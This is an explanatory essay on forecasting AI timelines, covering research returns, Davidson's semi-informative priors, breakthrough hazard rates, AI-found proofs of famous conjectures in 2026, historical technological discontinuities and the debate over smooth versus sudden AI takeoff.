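Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. These figures would replace the rough estimate of two-thirds, but they would not separate the effects of staff and computing if both keep growing together. The most informative records would therefore come from a company whose computing stalled while its staff kept growing, or the reverse.

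Ho and Whitfill propose creating that situation on purpose, in an experiment that randomly assigns researchers different computing budgets and compares how much they improve the software. If λ is 1 and computing has a weight of two-thirds, a group with four times as much computing as another of the same size should make progress about 2.5 times as fast at the start. If computing has no weight, the two groups should progress equally fast. The experimenters would have to agree beforehand on how to measure an improvement, and they would need many groups, because one good idea could easily outweigh the difference in budgets.

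Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well discoveries in small training runs carry over to large ones. Such tests would show which of Whitfill and Wu's two results is closer to the truth. Few organizations can afford them, because the final comparison needs a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

Another set of experiments would separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from better training data, which most measures of efficiency combine. If better data produced most of the gains, AI researchers might speed up progress less than r would lead one to expect. Ho and Whitfill do not think this result would rule out rapid acceleration, because AI researchers might still improve the data by filtering it or writing new problems for models to practise on.

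### Does slower progress on benchmarks show exhaustion?

A more direct argument for low returns doesn't depend on any of these estimates. The argument is that AI companies spend far more on research every year, yet scores on many familiar tests rise by fewer points than they used to, so the useful ideas must be running out.

Rising spending is weak evidence that the gains from AI research are being exhausted, because steady progress in chips also took growing effort. Some of the easy gains in AI are certainly gone. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data, each of which developers can do only once. But an r of 1.07 already allows for growing difficulty of this kind, so only a falling r would show exhaustion.

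Test scores can mislead because they cannot rise above 100%. Suppose AI improves steadily, with each year of progress multiplying the odds of a correct answer by four. A model that starts at 50% then scores 80% after one year, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. The yearly gains shrink from 30 points to 14 and then to about 4, so research seems to be running into diminishing returns even though progress has not slowed. On a very hard new test, the same steady improvement raises a model's score from 1.5% to 6% and then to 20%, so progress seems to be speeding up.

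Measures without this ceiling show no sign that progress is running out. The efficiency figures avoid the ceiling by fixing the score and measuring the computing needed to reach it, and most still show efficiency doubling in well under a year. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic points to a slowdown.

However, fast progress doesn't prove that returns have held up, because staff and computing have also been growing very quickly, and that growth can hide a falling r for years. To find out, researchers would have to compare efficiency growth with effort growth in successive periods, but for most of AI they have only one average rate covering several years. If efficiency growth fell while staff and computing kept growing at their old rates, that would be much better evidence of exhaustion than a test score that has stopped rising near 100%.

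## Breakthroughs as chance events

Estimates of the returns to research help a forecaster only if more progress of the same kind leads to the milestone. If AI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the forecaster has to guess when someone will have it. Forecasters usually treat the discovery as a chance event, like the decay of a radioactive atom.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened already. If the hazard rate h stays the same every year, then

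chance that the discovery is still missing after t years = (1 − h)^t

If the discovery has a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens, there is a 60% chance that it will still not have happened after ten years. The median wait is 13.5 years and the mean is 20. Because the hazard rate is constant, the mean remaining wait is still 20 years after 30 years without success. This assumption works for atoms, whose decay rates physicists have measured. But the hazard rate of a future discovery is unknown, and a long run of failures is some evidence that it is low.

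### Laplace's rule

To see how failure changes the estimate, suppose that a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The estimate for the first year is the average, 10.5%. An easy problem has an 11% chance of remaining unsolved for ten years, while a hard one has a 90% chance. A problem that is still open after ten years is therefore probably hard, and the estimate for the next year drops to 3%, even though the problem itself has not changed.

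Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out a version with every possible rate instead of two. He treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n failed trials and no successes, his rule of succession gives

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI researchers usually date their field to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 they had gone 64 years without building AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance that AGI arrives in the next year and a 20% chance that it arrives in the 16 years to 2036.

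Davidson considers this much too high, because the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance for the first ten years rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month and falls to 83% if each lasts two years.

### Choosing the chance of early success

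Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability p, which is the chance that the very first year of work succeeds. The rule becomes

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

and the chance of success within the next m trials is m ÷ (1/p + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where p is one half. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because p comes from rough knowledge about how long ambitious projects take.

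Davidson's central value for p is 1/300. By 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without success, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + 70), or about 0.3%. The chance within ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%.

The value of 1/300 comes partly from a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers have achieved, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so Davidson lowered the odds to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a p of about 1/300. If only two technologies so far have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, that suggests an upper limit on p of about 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100. That range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

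With p this low, past failure matters little. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who started at 1/300 already expected a long wait. A forecaster who gives AGI a much lower chance of arriving in the coming decade must have believed from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

### What counts as a trial

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, since ten researchers worked on AI in some early years and thousands do now. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research done to date, measured in researcher-years.

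Davidson took 4.3% a year, the average for research in the United States since 1930, as the normal rate of growth, and estimated that AI research had grown by 11% a year. The total increases by 1% about 4.2 times in a year at the normal rate and 10.5 times at the AI rate. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years, for both past failures and future attempts. In the example above, 70 years of failure become 174 and the next ten years become 25, which raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 25 ÷ 498, or 5%.

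A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run so far. Computing has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so the coming years contain even more trials. These are Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
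| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column excludes failures before 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Someone who thinks AGI could not have been built on earlier machines has no reason to treat those years as evidence against it. Davidson gave the three kinds of trial equal weight, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

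Davidson designed the method for someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived. It deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson warned that this made the near-term figures too high, because AI was then nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them far too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give far higher chances because they rely on measurements of what AI can do. The 8% from Davidson's method is best read as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at any AI system.

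### Several missing insights

A forecaster may think that AI needs several discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. If each takes an exponentially distributed time with the same average, the total wait follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution. For k discoveries,

chance that all have arrived by time t = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

where x is t divided by the average wait for one discovery.

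If three discoveries must come one after another and each takes two years on average, the mean wait for all three is six years and the median is about 5.3. Five years is 2.5 times the average wait for one discovery, so the chance that at least one is still missing after five years is e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2), or about 0.54. The chance that all three have arrived by then is therefore about 46%.

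The sequence makes very early success unlikely. The chance that all three discoveries arrive in the first year is only 1.4%, compared with 15% for a single discovery that also takes six years on average. The hazard rate then rises, because it becomes increasingly likely that only the last discovery remains.

The number of discoveries matters enormously:

| Missing discoveries | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
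|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 92% | 99% |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 46% | 88% |
| 6 | 11.3 years | 4% | 38% |

The idea that AGI requires many steps justifies a late forecast only if the forecaster claims to know that several steps remain. Davidson modelled AGI as a series of steps and found that after 50 years the yearly chance of success was within a factor of about two of the simple model's. This was partly because Davidson kept the chance of success within the first century the same, so a low chance in the early decades meant a higher one later. The model also left open how many steps researchers had already completed, and by 2020 perhaps only one was left.

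### Do current methods lack key ideas?

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI will come from combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which have to be discovered in order. A model of this process might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, stretched to fit the number of people doing original research. Instead of building one, Benson-Tilsen gave rough guesses of a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the first 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075.

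The argument rests on Benson-Tilsen's view that language models mostly copy their concepts from the data and, unlike people, do not change them to fit new situations. More computing does not fix this if progress depends on original thinking about intelligence, which may be scarce because many new AI researchers work on scaling up and varying existing ideas. This is also an objection to Davidson's third kind of trial, since the amount of computing could double many times without producing the missing ideas.

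Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, also expects language models to lack something essential. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes stood by this view but regretted the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at many things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Chess programs, for example, keep getting better with no sign of levelling off, but they will never run a company. Byrnes doesn't think this rules out advanced AI arriving early, since 10 or 20 years is enough time to invent a new technique and develop it fully.

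Abram Demski, another AI researcher, argued the opposing view in a discussion with Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). He gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. Early language models only imitated human writing, which limited what they could learn. In 2022 developers added training on people's judgments of the answers, so the limit became what people can recognize as good. In 2024 they began training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which removed the need for human judgment in those subjects. Developers had therefore overcome two supposed limits in about two years, without a new theory of intelligence.

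One participant in the debate compared improving AI to whack-a-mole, because fixing each shortcoming reveals another. Demski accepted the comparison but pointed out that AI developers get unlimited retries and need to fix only the shortcomings that stop AI from helping with the rest.

Demski conceded at the time that language models could not prove new theorems. Their proofs looked plausible but contained basic logical errors, which newer models only made harder to spot. Little more than a year later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This supports Demski on that one gap, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI can form new concepts as people do, because there is no agreed test for that and a proof may only need to combine existing concepts in a new way.

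The lack of agreed tests also prevents anyone from counting the missing insights. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists six landmarks on the way to current AI, from neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Such a list is easy to write in hindsight, but in 2016 nobody could have named the transformer as a missing idea. The list also leaves out ideas that seemed essential and turned out not to be. Benson-Tilsen adds that researchers often find a weak version of an idea and count the idea as done. For example, a program that learns a game by playing against itself uses only a small part of what children do when they play.

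Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for the next idea as important as the transformer, instead of counting breakthroughs. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting n more. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so the median wait is nine years, with a 25% chance that the next such idea arrives within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, the 25% point is about five years away. Even someone who is sure that current methods are insufficient should therefore take early dates for advanced AI seriously.

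The conclusion is sensible, but the 25% figure is only as reliable as Lindy's law, which is Laplace's rule with very short trials and so has the same bias towards early success. If ideas of this importance had a first-trial probability of 1/20, the chance of one in the next three years, after nine years without one, would be about 10%. The result also depends on which past ideas count as equally important. If the reasoning models of 2024 were as big a step as the transformer, the time since the last such idea would be only two years instead of nine.

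### Discovery as search

None of these models describes where discoveries come from. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum treated research as repeated draws from a collection of possible techniques. Each draw has a random quality and is useful only if it beats the best technique so far.

Suppose researchers have made 1,000 draws from the same collection. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a record is 1 in 1,000. In general, the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n. On average, a thousand draws produce about 7.5 records and a million produce about 14. To keep records coming at a steady rate, researchers must therefore increase the total number of draws by the same percentage every year. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly level while the number of researchers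 rose steeply.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success also falls roughly as 1/n, but it falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In Kortum's model, researchers may know exactly how hard the search is, and records become rarer because each one raises the standard for the next.

How much a record improves the technology depends on how rare the best techniques are. If the share of techniques better than A falls in proportion to A^(−β), Kortum's model leads to the earlier idea production function, with β as the difficulty exponent and λ equal to 1. Exponentially growing research then produces exponential progress. If excellent techniques are rarer, with their share falling exponentially with A, the same growth in research adds only a constant amount to A each year, the pattern Philippon found in national productivity. Nobody can see the best techniques before finding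 them, so past records give only indirect evidence about which case applies.

Martin Weitzman, another economist, argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the supply of possible ideas need not run out, because new ideas come from combining old ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and 200 can form 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. There are soon far more combinations than anyone could examine, and progress then depends on how many of them researchers can test and develop into something useful.

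Both accounts suggest ways AI could change the rate of discovery. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, compares research to opening doors along an endless corridor. People mostly try doors close to what they already know, because their work tends to have less impact the further they move from their own field. That penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A model trained on the literature of every field can try doors all along the corridor. Google DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. In Kortum's terms, AI can make more draws, and perhaps better ones. But Jones stresses that opening a door is often only the start of a project. Somebody still has to make each material and test whether it is useful, so Weitzman's limit on testing still applies.

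### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics is a good place to test these models because it is clear when a problem was posed and when it was solved. Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts collected famous conjectures from Wikipedia for *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). The share still unsolved after a given number of years closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture had a constant chance of about 0.6% of being solved each year. Davidson included this rate among the comparisons for AGI but trusted it least, because building AGI may have little in common with proving a theorem.

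The data have some biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Conjectures also become famous partly because they resist solution, which would make the rate look too low. Very few conjectures have stayed open long enough to show what happens after several centuries.

A constant rate also differs from what Laplace's rule of succession predicts. For a conjecture that has been open for 20 years, the rule gives a 4.5% chance of a solution in the next year, more than seven times the fitted rate. The two agree only for conjectures about as old as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. By 2026 it had been open for 167 years, so the rule gave a chance of 1 ÷ 169, or 0.6%, of a proof that year.

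On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

By itself, this does not show that 0.6% was wrong. If each of 129 conjectures has a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, there is a 53% chance that at least one will be, and whichever one is solved will look like a remarkable coincidence to anyone who calculates its odds afterwards. A fair test needs a list drawn up beforehand. One prediction market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, used Wikipedia's list as it stood in August 2025. Late that year, traders gave AI about a 13% chance of solving any of them before 2027. The market was small and used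 play money, so it is weak evidence of what well-informed mathematicians expected.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems are a better list because the institute chose them in 2000. Six were still open at the start of 2026. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the institute said in September that OpenAI's agents had apparently settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. If each problem has a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, two or more of the six should be solved in the same year about once in 1,900 years. The chance of this happening at least once in the 26 years since 2000 is below 2%.

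That calculation assumes that the problems were solved independently, but AI helped to solve both. A new search method raises the hazard rate of many problems at once, so solutions cluster more than they would if each problem had a fixed rate.

### When the searcher changes

People have tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, as Gusev and Bernal Neira report. If an hour of an agent's work counts as an hour of a mathematician's, that is about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, but a model that treats each calendar year as one trial would count it as about a hundredth of a trial.

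The change was also recent. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. By the spring of 2026, AI models had solved more than half of the research-level problems in the First Proof test, with varying amounts of human help. A forecaster who had estimated AI's rate of success from the first few years of this work would not have predicted this.

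Forecasters had a more specific warning about the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that every point in a certain infinite set lies on one line. In 2020 mathematicians could prove this for about 42% of the points. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to more than 66%, after generating over 600 initial ideas and coordinating about 60 other agents. Forecasts for the next few months should have given that result far more weight than the previous 167 years without a proof.

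Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This figure approximates a success rate, and it is much more useful than a list of successes because it accounts for the failures. For comparison, at a rate of 0.6% a year, about 24 of 4,000 famous conjectures would be resolved in a year.

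The ratio of 372 to 24 still does not measure how much AI has raised the hazard rate. Most of the 4,000 problems are less famous than those in Bergal's data and may be much easier, and progress on a problem is less than a solution. A second attempt by the same model would not solve another 9%, because the first attempt has already removed the problems that were easiest for it. A better model would have a new and unknown chance of success on the remaining problems.

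Davidson's method allows for such a change by letting the forecaster choose the year from which failures count. For AI working on a famous conjecture, that year might be 2025. But with only one year of failures, the formula returns almost exactly what the forecaster put in. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 1% chance for the next year, and one of 1/10 gives 9%. Because the AI's record is too short to change the estimate much, the forecaster has to rely on direct measurements, such as success rates on problems chosen in advance.

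The results in mathematics show that AI can find ideas that people had failed to find for a very long time. This is encouraging but only partly relevant to the insights that AI itself may be missing. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof in hours or days, so agents can quickly discard bad ideas. But to test a new way for AI to learn, researchers have to train a model and see what it can do, which takes computing power and sometimes months. Forecasters therefore have good reason to shorten the expected wait for ideas that a small experiment can confirm, and much less reason to shorten it for ideas that work only in the largest training runs.

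## Whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps

Breakthroughs that arrive at random can still produce a steady trend, as long as there are many of them and none is very large. If a few large ones supply most of the progress, a forecaster who extrapolates the trend may be years too early or too late. People who argue about whether AI will "jump" also tend to mean different things by the word, and these differences affect when they predict advanced AI will arrive.

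### A higher level, a steeper slope or a stack of curves

Suppose that an index of AI ability stands at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. One discovery might add 20 points at once and leave the yearly gain at 10. A different discovery might add nothing at first but double the yearly gain to 20. These are the waits for three targets:

| Target | Old trend | One-time jump of 20 points | Doubled slope |
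|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 years | None | 1 year |
| 140 | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 200 | 10 years | 8 years | 5 years |

The one-time jump saves at most two years. The steeper slope halves the time needed to reach any milestone, so it saves the most time on distant ones. Both discoveries lead to a score of 140 after two years, so a forecaster who had only the first and last scores couldn't tell which had happened.

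A straight trend can also be the sum of several S-shaped curves. A new method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as developers use up its best ideas. Suppose each method eventually adds 30 points to the index, takes four years to go from 10% to 90% of that gain, and reaches its fastest growth three years after the previous method did. The index then rises by between 9.4 and 10.6 points a year, which looks like a straight line. If each method takes two years instead of four to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, the pace swings between 4.5 and 16.7 points a year.

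The line stays straight only while new methods keep coming. If no method followed the latest one, the index would still be rising by 9.4 points a year when that method was growing fastest, but by only 1.2 points a year three years later. The chart would show almost no sign of the slowdown beforehand.

### Why many small steps look smooth

Suppose that software becomes three times as efficient every year through separate improvements of equal size. The number of improvements needed is

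steps per year = ln 3 ÷ ln(1 + size of each step)

If steps arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the average is 110 steps a year, the number typically differs from that by about 10, or roughly 10%. The last two columns show how much the yearly gain would typically vary, first in doublings and then as a factor.

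| Size of each step | Steps per year | Typical variation | Typical yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 10% | 2.7-fold to 3.3-fold |
| 10% | 11.5 | 29% | 2.2-fold to 4.1-fold |
| 50% | 2.7 | 60% | 1.5-fold to 5.8-fold |

If progress came in 50% steps, about one year in 15 would bring no progress at all. A decade, though, would bring about 27 steps, and the total would typically vary by only 19%. Large steps are therefore a bigger problem for one-year forecasts than for ten-year forecasts.

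The assumption that improvements are independent matters a great deal. If each discovery sets off ten improvements of 1% at once, a year contains only 11 bursts, and its progress varies by 30% instead of 10%. AI companies also copy one another's methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so their good and bad years are likely to coincide.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which are sudden gains worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. They collected about ninety suggestions, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from a bounty on the group's website, others from questions on social media or image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers pursued the cases for which they could find data.

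They measured each jump in years, by calculating how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress and subtracting the time that actually passed. In their example, a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump was 95 years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 38 trends. Ten events caused jumps of more than 100 years' worth of progress in clear trends. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Five more events caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy or too short for that to be remarkable.

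On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Large jumps are therefore unlikely in any given decade but too important to ignore. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Jumps were much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

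The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with a straight or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster and faster. If ships in general followed the same accelerating curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. That curve implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

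The search found little in AI. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But measuring jumps in years makes them look small in a fast-growing field. A sudden gain of 20% is worth 18 years of progress in a technology that improves by 1% a year, but only two months in one that triples every year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, even a ten-year jump would require a ten-billion-fold gain. A two-year jump could therefore disrupt an AI timeline and still be far too small for the list.

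Grace's most useful finding for forecasters may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards, instead of assuming that progress will continue at the old rate from a higher level.

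### Gradual progress or a sudden threshold?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether AI will progress smoothly or in jumps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention providing a starting point for others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that intelligence probably consists of many specialized tools, which developers would have to improve one by one.

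Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large advances occur, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the known distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether AI research depends unusually heavily on a few big advances by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated, since citations are spread among papers in much the same way in most disciplines. Hanson acknowledged that the test would fail if citations depended only on how a paper ranks within its field, because citations would then be spread the same way in every field, however large its biggest advances were.

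Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the same question in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies that spend heavily on a technology find the easy gains quickly, which leaves few large ones for a newcomer. On this view, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers held the record. Even then, the jump amounted to only a few years of progress.

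Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but argues that its effects could be much smaller. His examples include a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 1,001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. He sees the same pattern in evolution, because human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees but only humans build spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

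The historical cases give Christiano and Hanson good reason to treat gradual progress as the default, since large jumps were rare even in trends that people had picked for being jumpy. But some of the cases fit Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. The speed and range of aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but aeroplanes did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Two pilots managed it in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace points out that in such cases a forecaster who followed the underlying trends could have predicted the jump.

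For AI timelines, the milestone's definition therefore matters as much as how smoothly the technology improves. A score on a capability index will probably rise gradually, but a company may become able to do without its researchers suddenly, because an AI that does 95% of the job still needs people for the rest. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster needs to know how capable AI must be to replace the researchers, as well as how fast it is improving.

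The argument from heavy spending is harder to test, because Grace leaves open whether trends that receive more effort have fewer jumps. Christiano also allows that sudden progress would become more plausible if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. The Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, brought a similar surge of money into research on explosives.

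### The transformer and reasoning models

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is an obvious candidate for a jump in AI, but its benefits arrived gradually because it saves the most computing in large training runs. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one at first, and its advantage doubles whenever training runs grow tenfold. When runs are 10,000 times as large, the new design is 32 times as efficient as the old one. A chart of efficiency would show a modest step in the year of the invention and then a steeper slope for as long as developers kept scaling up, because most of the gain depends on later spending on larger runs.

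Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a better-documented case. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability to test whether progress had sped up. One was a single straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Others bent upward by different amounts, and the steepest reached infinity on a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the comparison. This is a fairer test than picking the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

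Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. The result also held after a correction for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

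The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the difference. But the record also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could easily go unnoticed.

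The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that AI companies can't train on a test itself but can pay for new training data that looks almost the same, and that they tend to solve the problems they concentrate on. A steeper line for mathematics may therefore partly reflect where companies put their effort.

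Epoch AI's result is strong evidence that progress on these measures sped up around 2024. It doesn't show that progress is still speeding up, because several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The pair of lines implies that progress will continue at a steady, faster pace, while some of the curves imply that it will keep getting faster each year.

### Could the faster pace be temporary?

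The change of slope may also be temporary if, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, it came from the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and 1% of it goes to reinforcement learning. If the company increases the compute for reinforcement learning 40-fold a year, reinforcement learning will take up the whole budget after two years. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the budget, fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase brings the same improvement, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning then falls by more than 60%.

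This explanation fits the timing, because the pace changed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI could still do little to help its own developers. It also fits the subjects in which progress sped up. But by late 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown it predicts. In METR's latest estimate, time horizons were still doubling in under four months, and its assessment of Anthropic pointed to a further acceleration in the year to October.

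AI may have begun to speed up its own development just as reinforcement learning stopped growing so quickly. If so, the two S-shaped curves would together look like one steep line. Forecast dates depend on how much each contributed, but nobody could tell that from the line alone. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 15 points a year in August 2026. Another 30 points would take two years at that pace but four if the pace fell by half.

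### Do breakthroughs use up the ideas that follow?

If progress is a stack of S-curves, starting each new curve takes new ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each big success in AI makes new ideas scarcer by drawing researchers away from everything else. They analysed the titles and abstracts of 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

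They treat every distinct noun as an idea. An idea is established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It dies after three years in a row without meeting that standard, though it can come back later. The number of active ideas is the number that have ever been established minus those that are currently dead. Lu and colleagues then fitted an S-curve with a possible decline at the end to each of three periods, divided by AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017:

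active ideas = [n₀ + K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))] × e^(−d(t − s))

Here n₀ is the number of ideas at the start of the period, and K is how many more the field can support. The parameter r sets how quickly the number grows, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. The last factor applies only after year s, when the number starts to fall below the S-curve, and d is the rate of that fall.

Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later dropped below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. In the wave of research on large language models since 2022, the number began to bend downward before reaching the new ceiling. Lu and colleagues caution that this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

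Missing data is also most likely to affect those last years. Lu and colleagues used a copy of the database from December 2025, which would lack some of that year's papers, and they count an idea as established in 2024 only if ten papers from 2025 use it. But the number of papers has grown enormously, which makes it easier for any noun to appear in ten of them, so the earlier declines are harder to dismiss.

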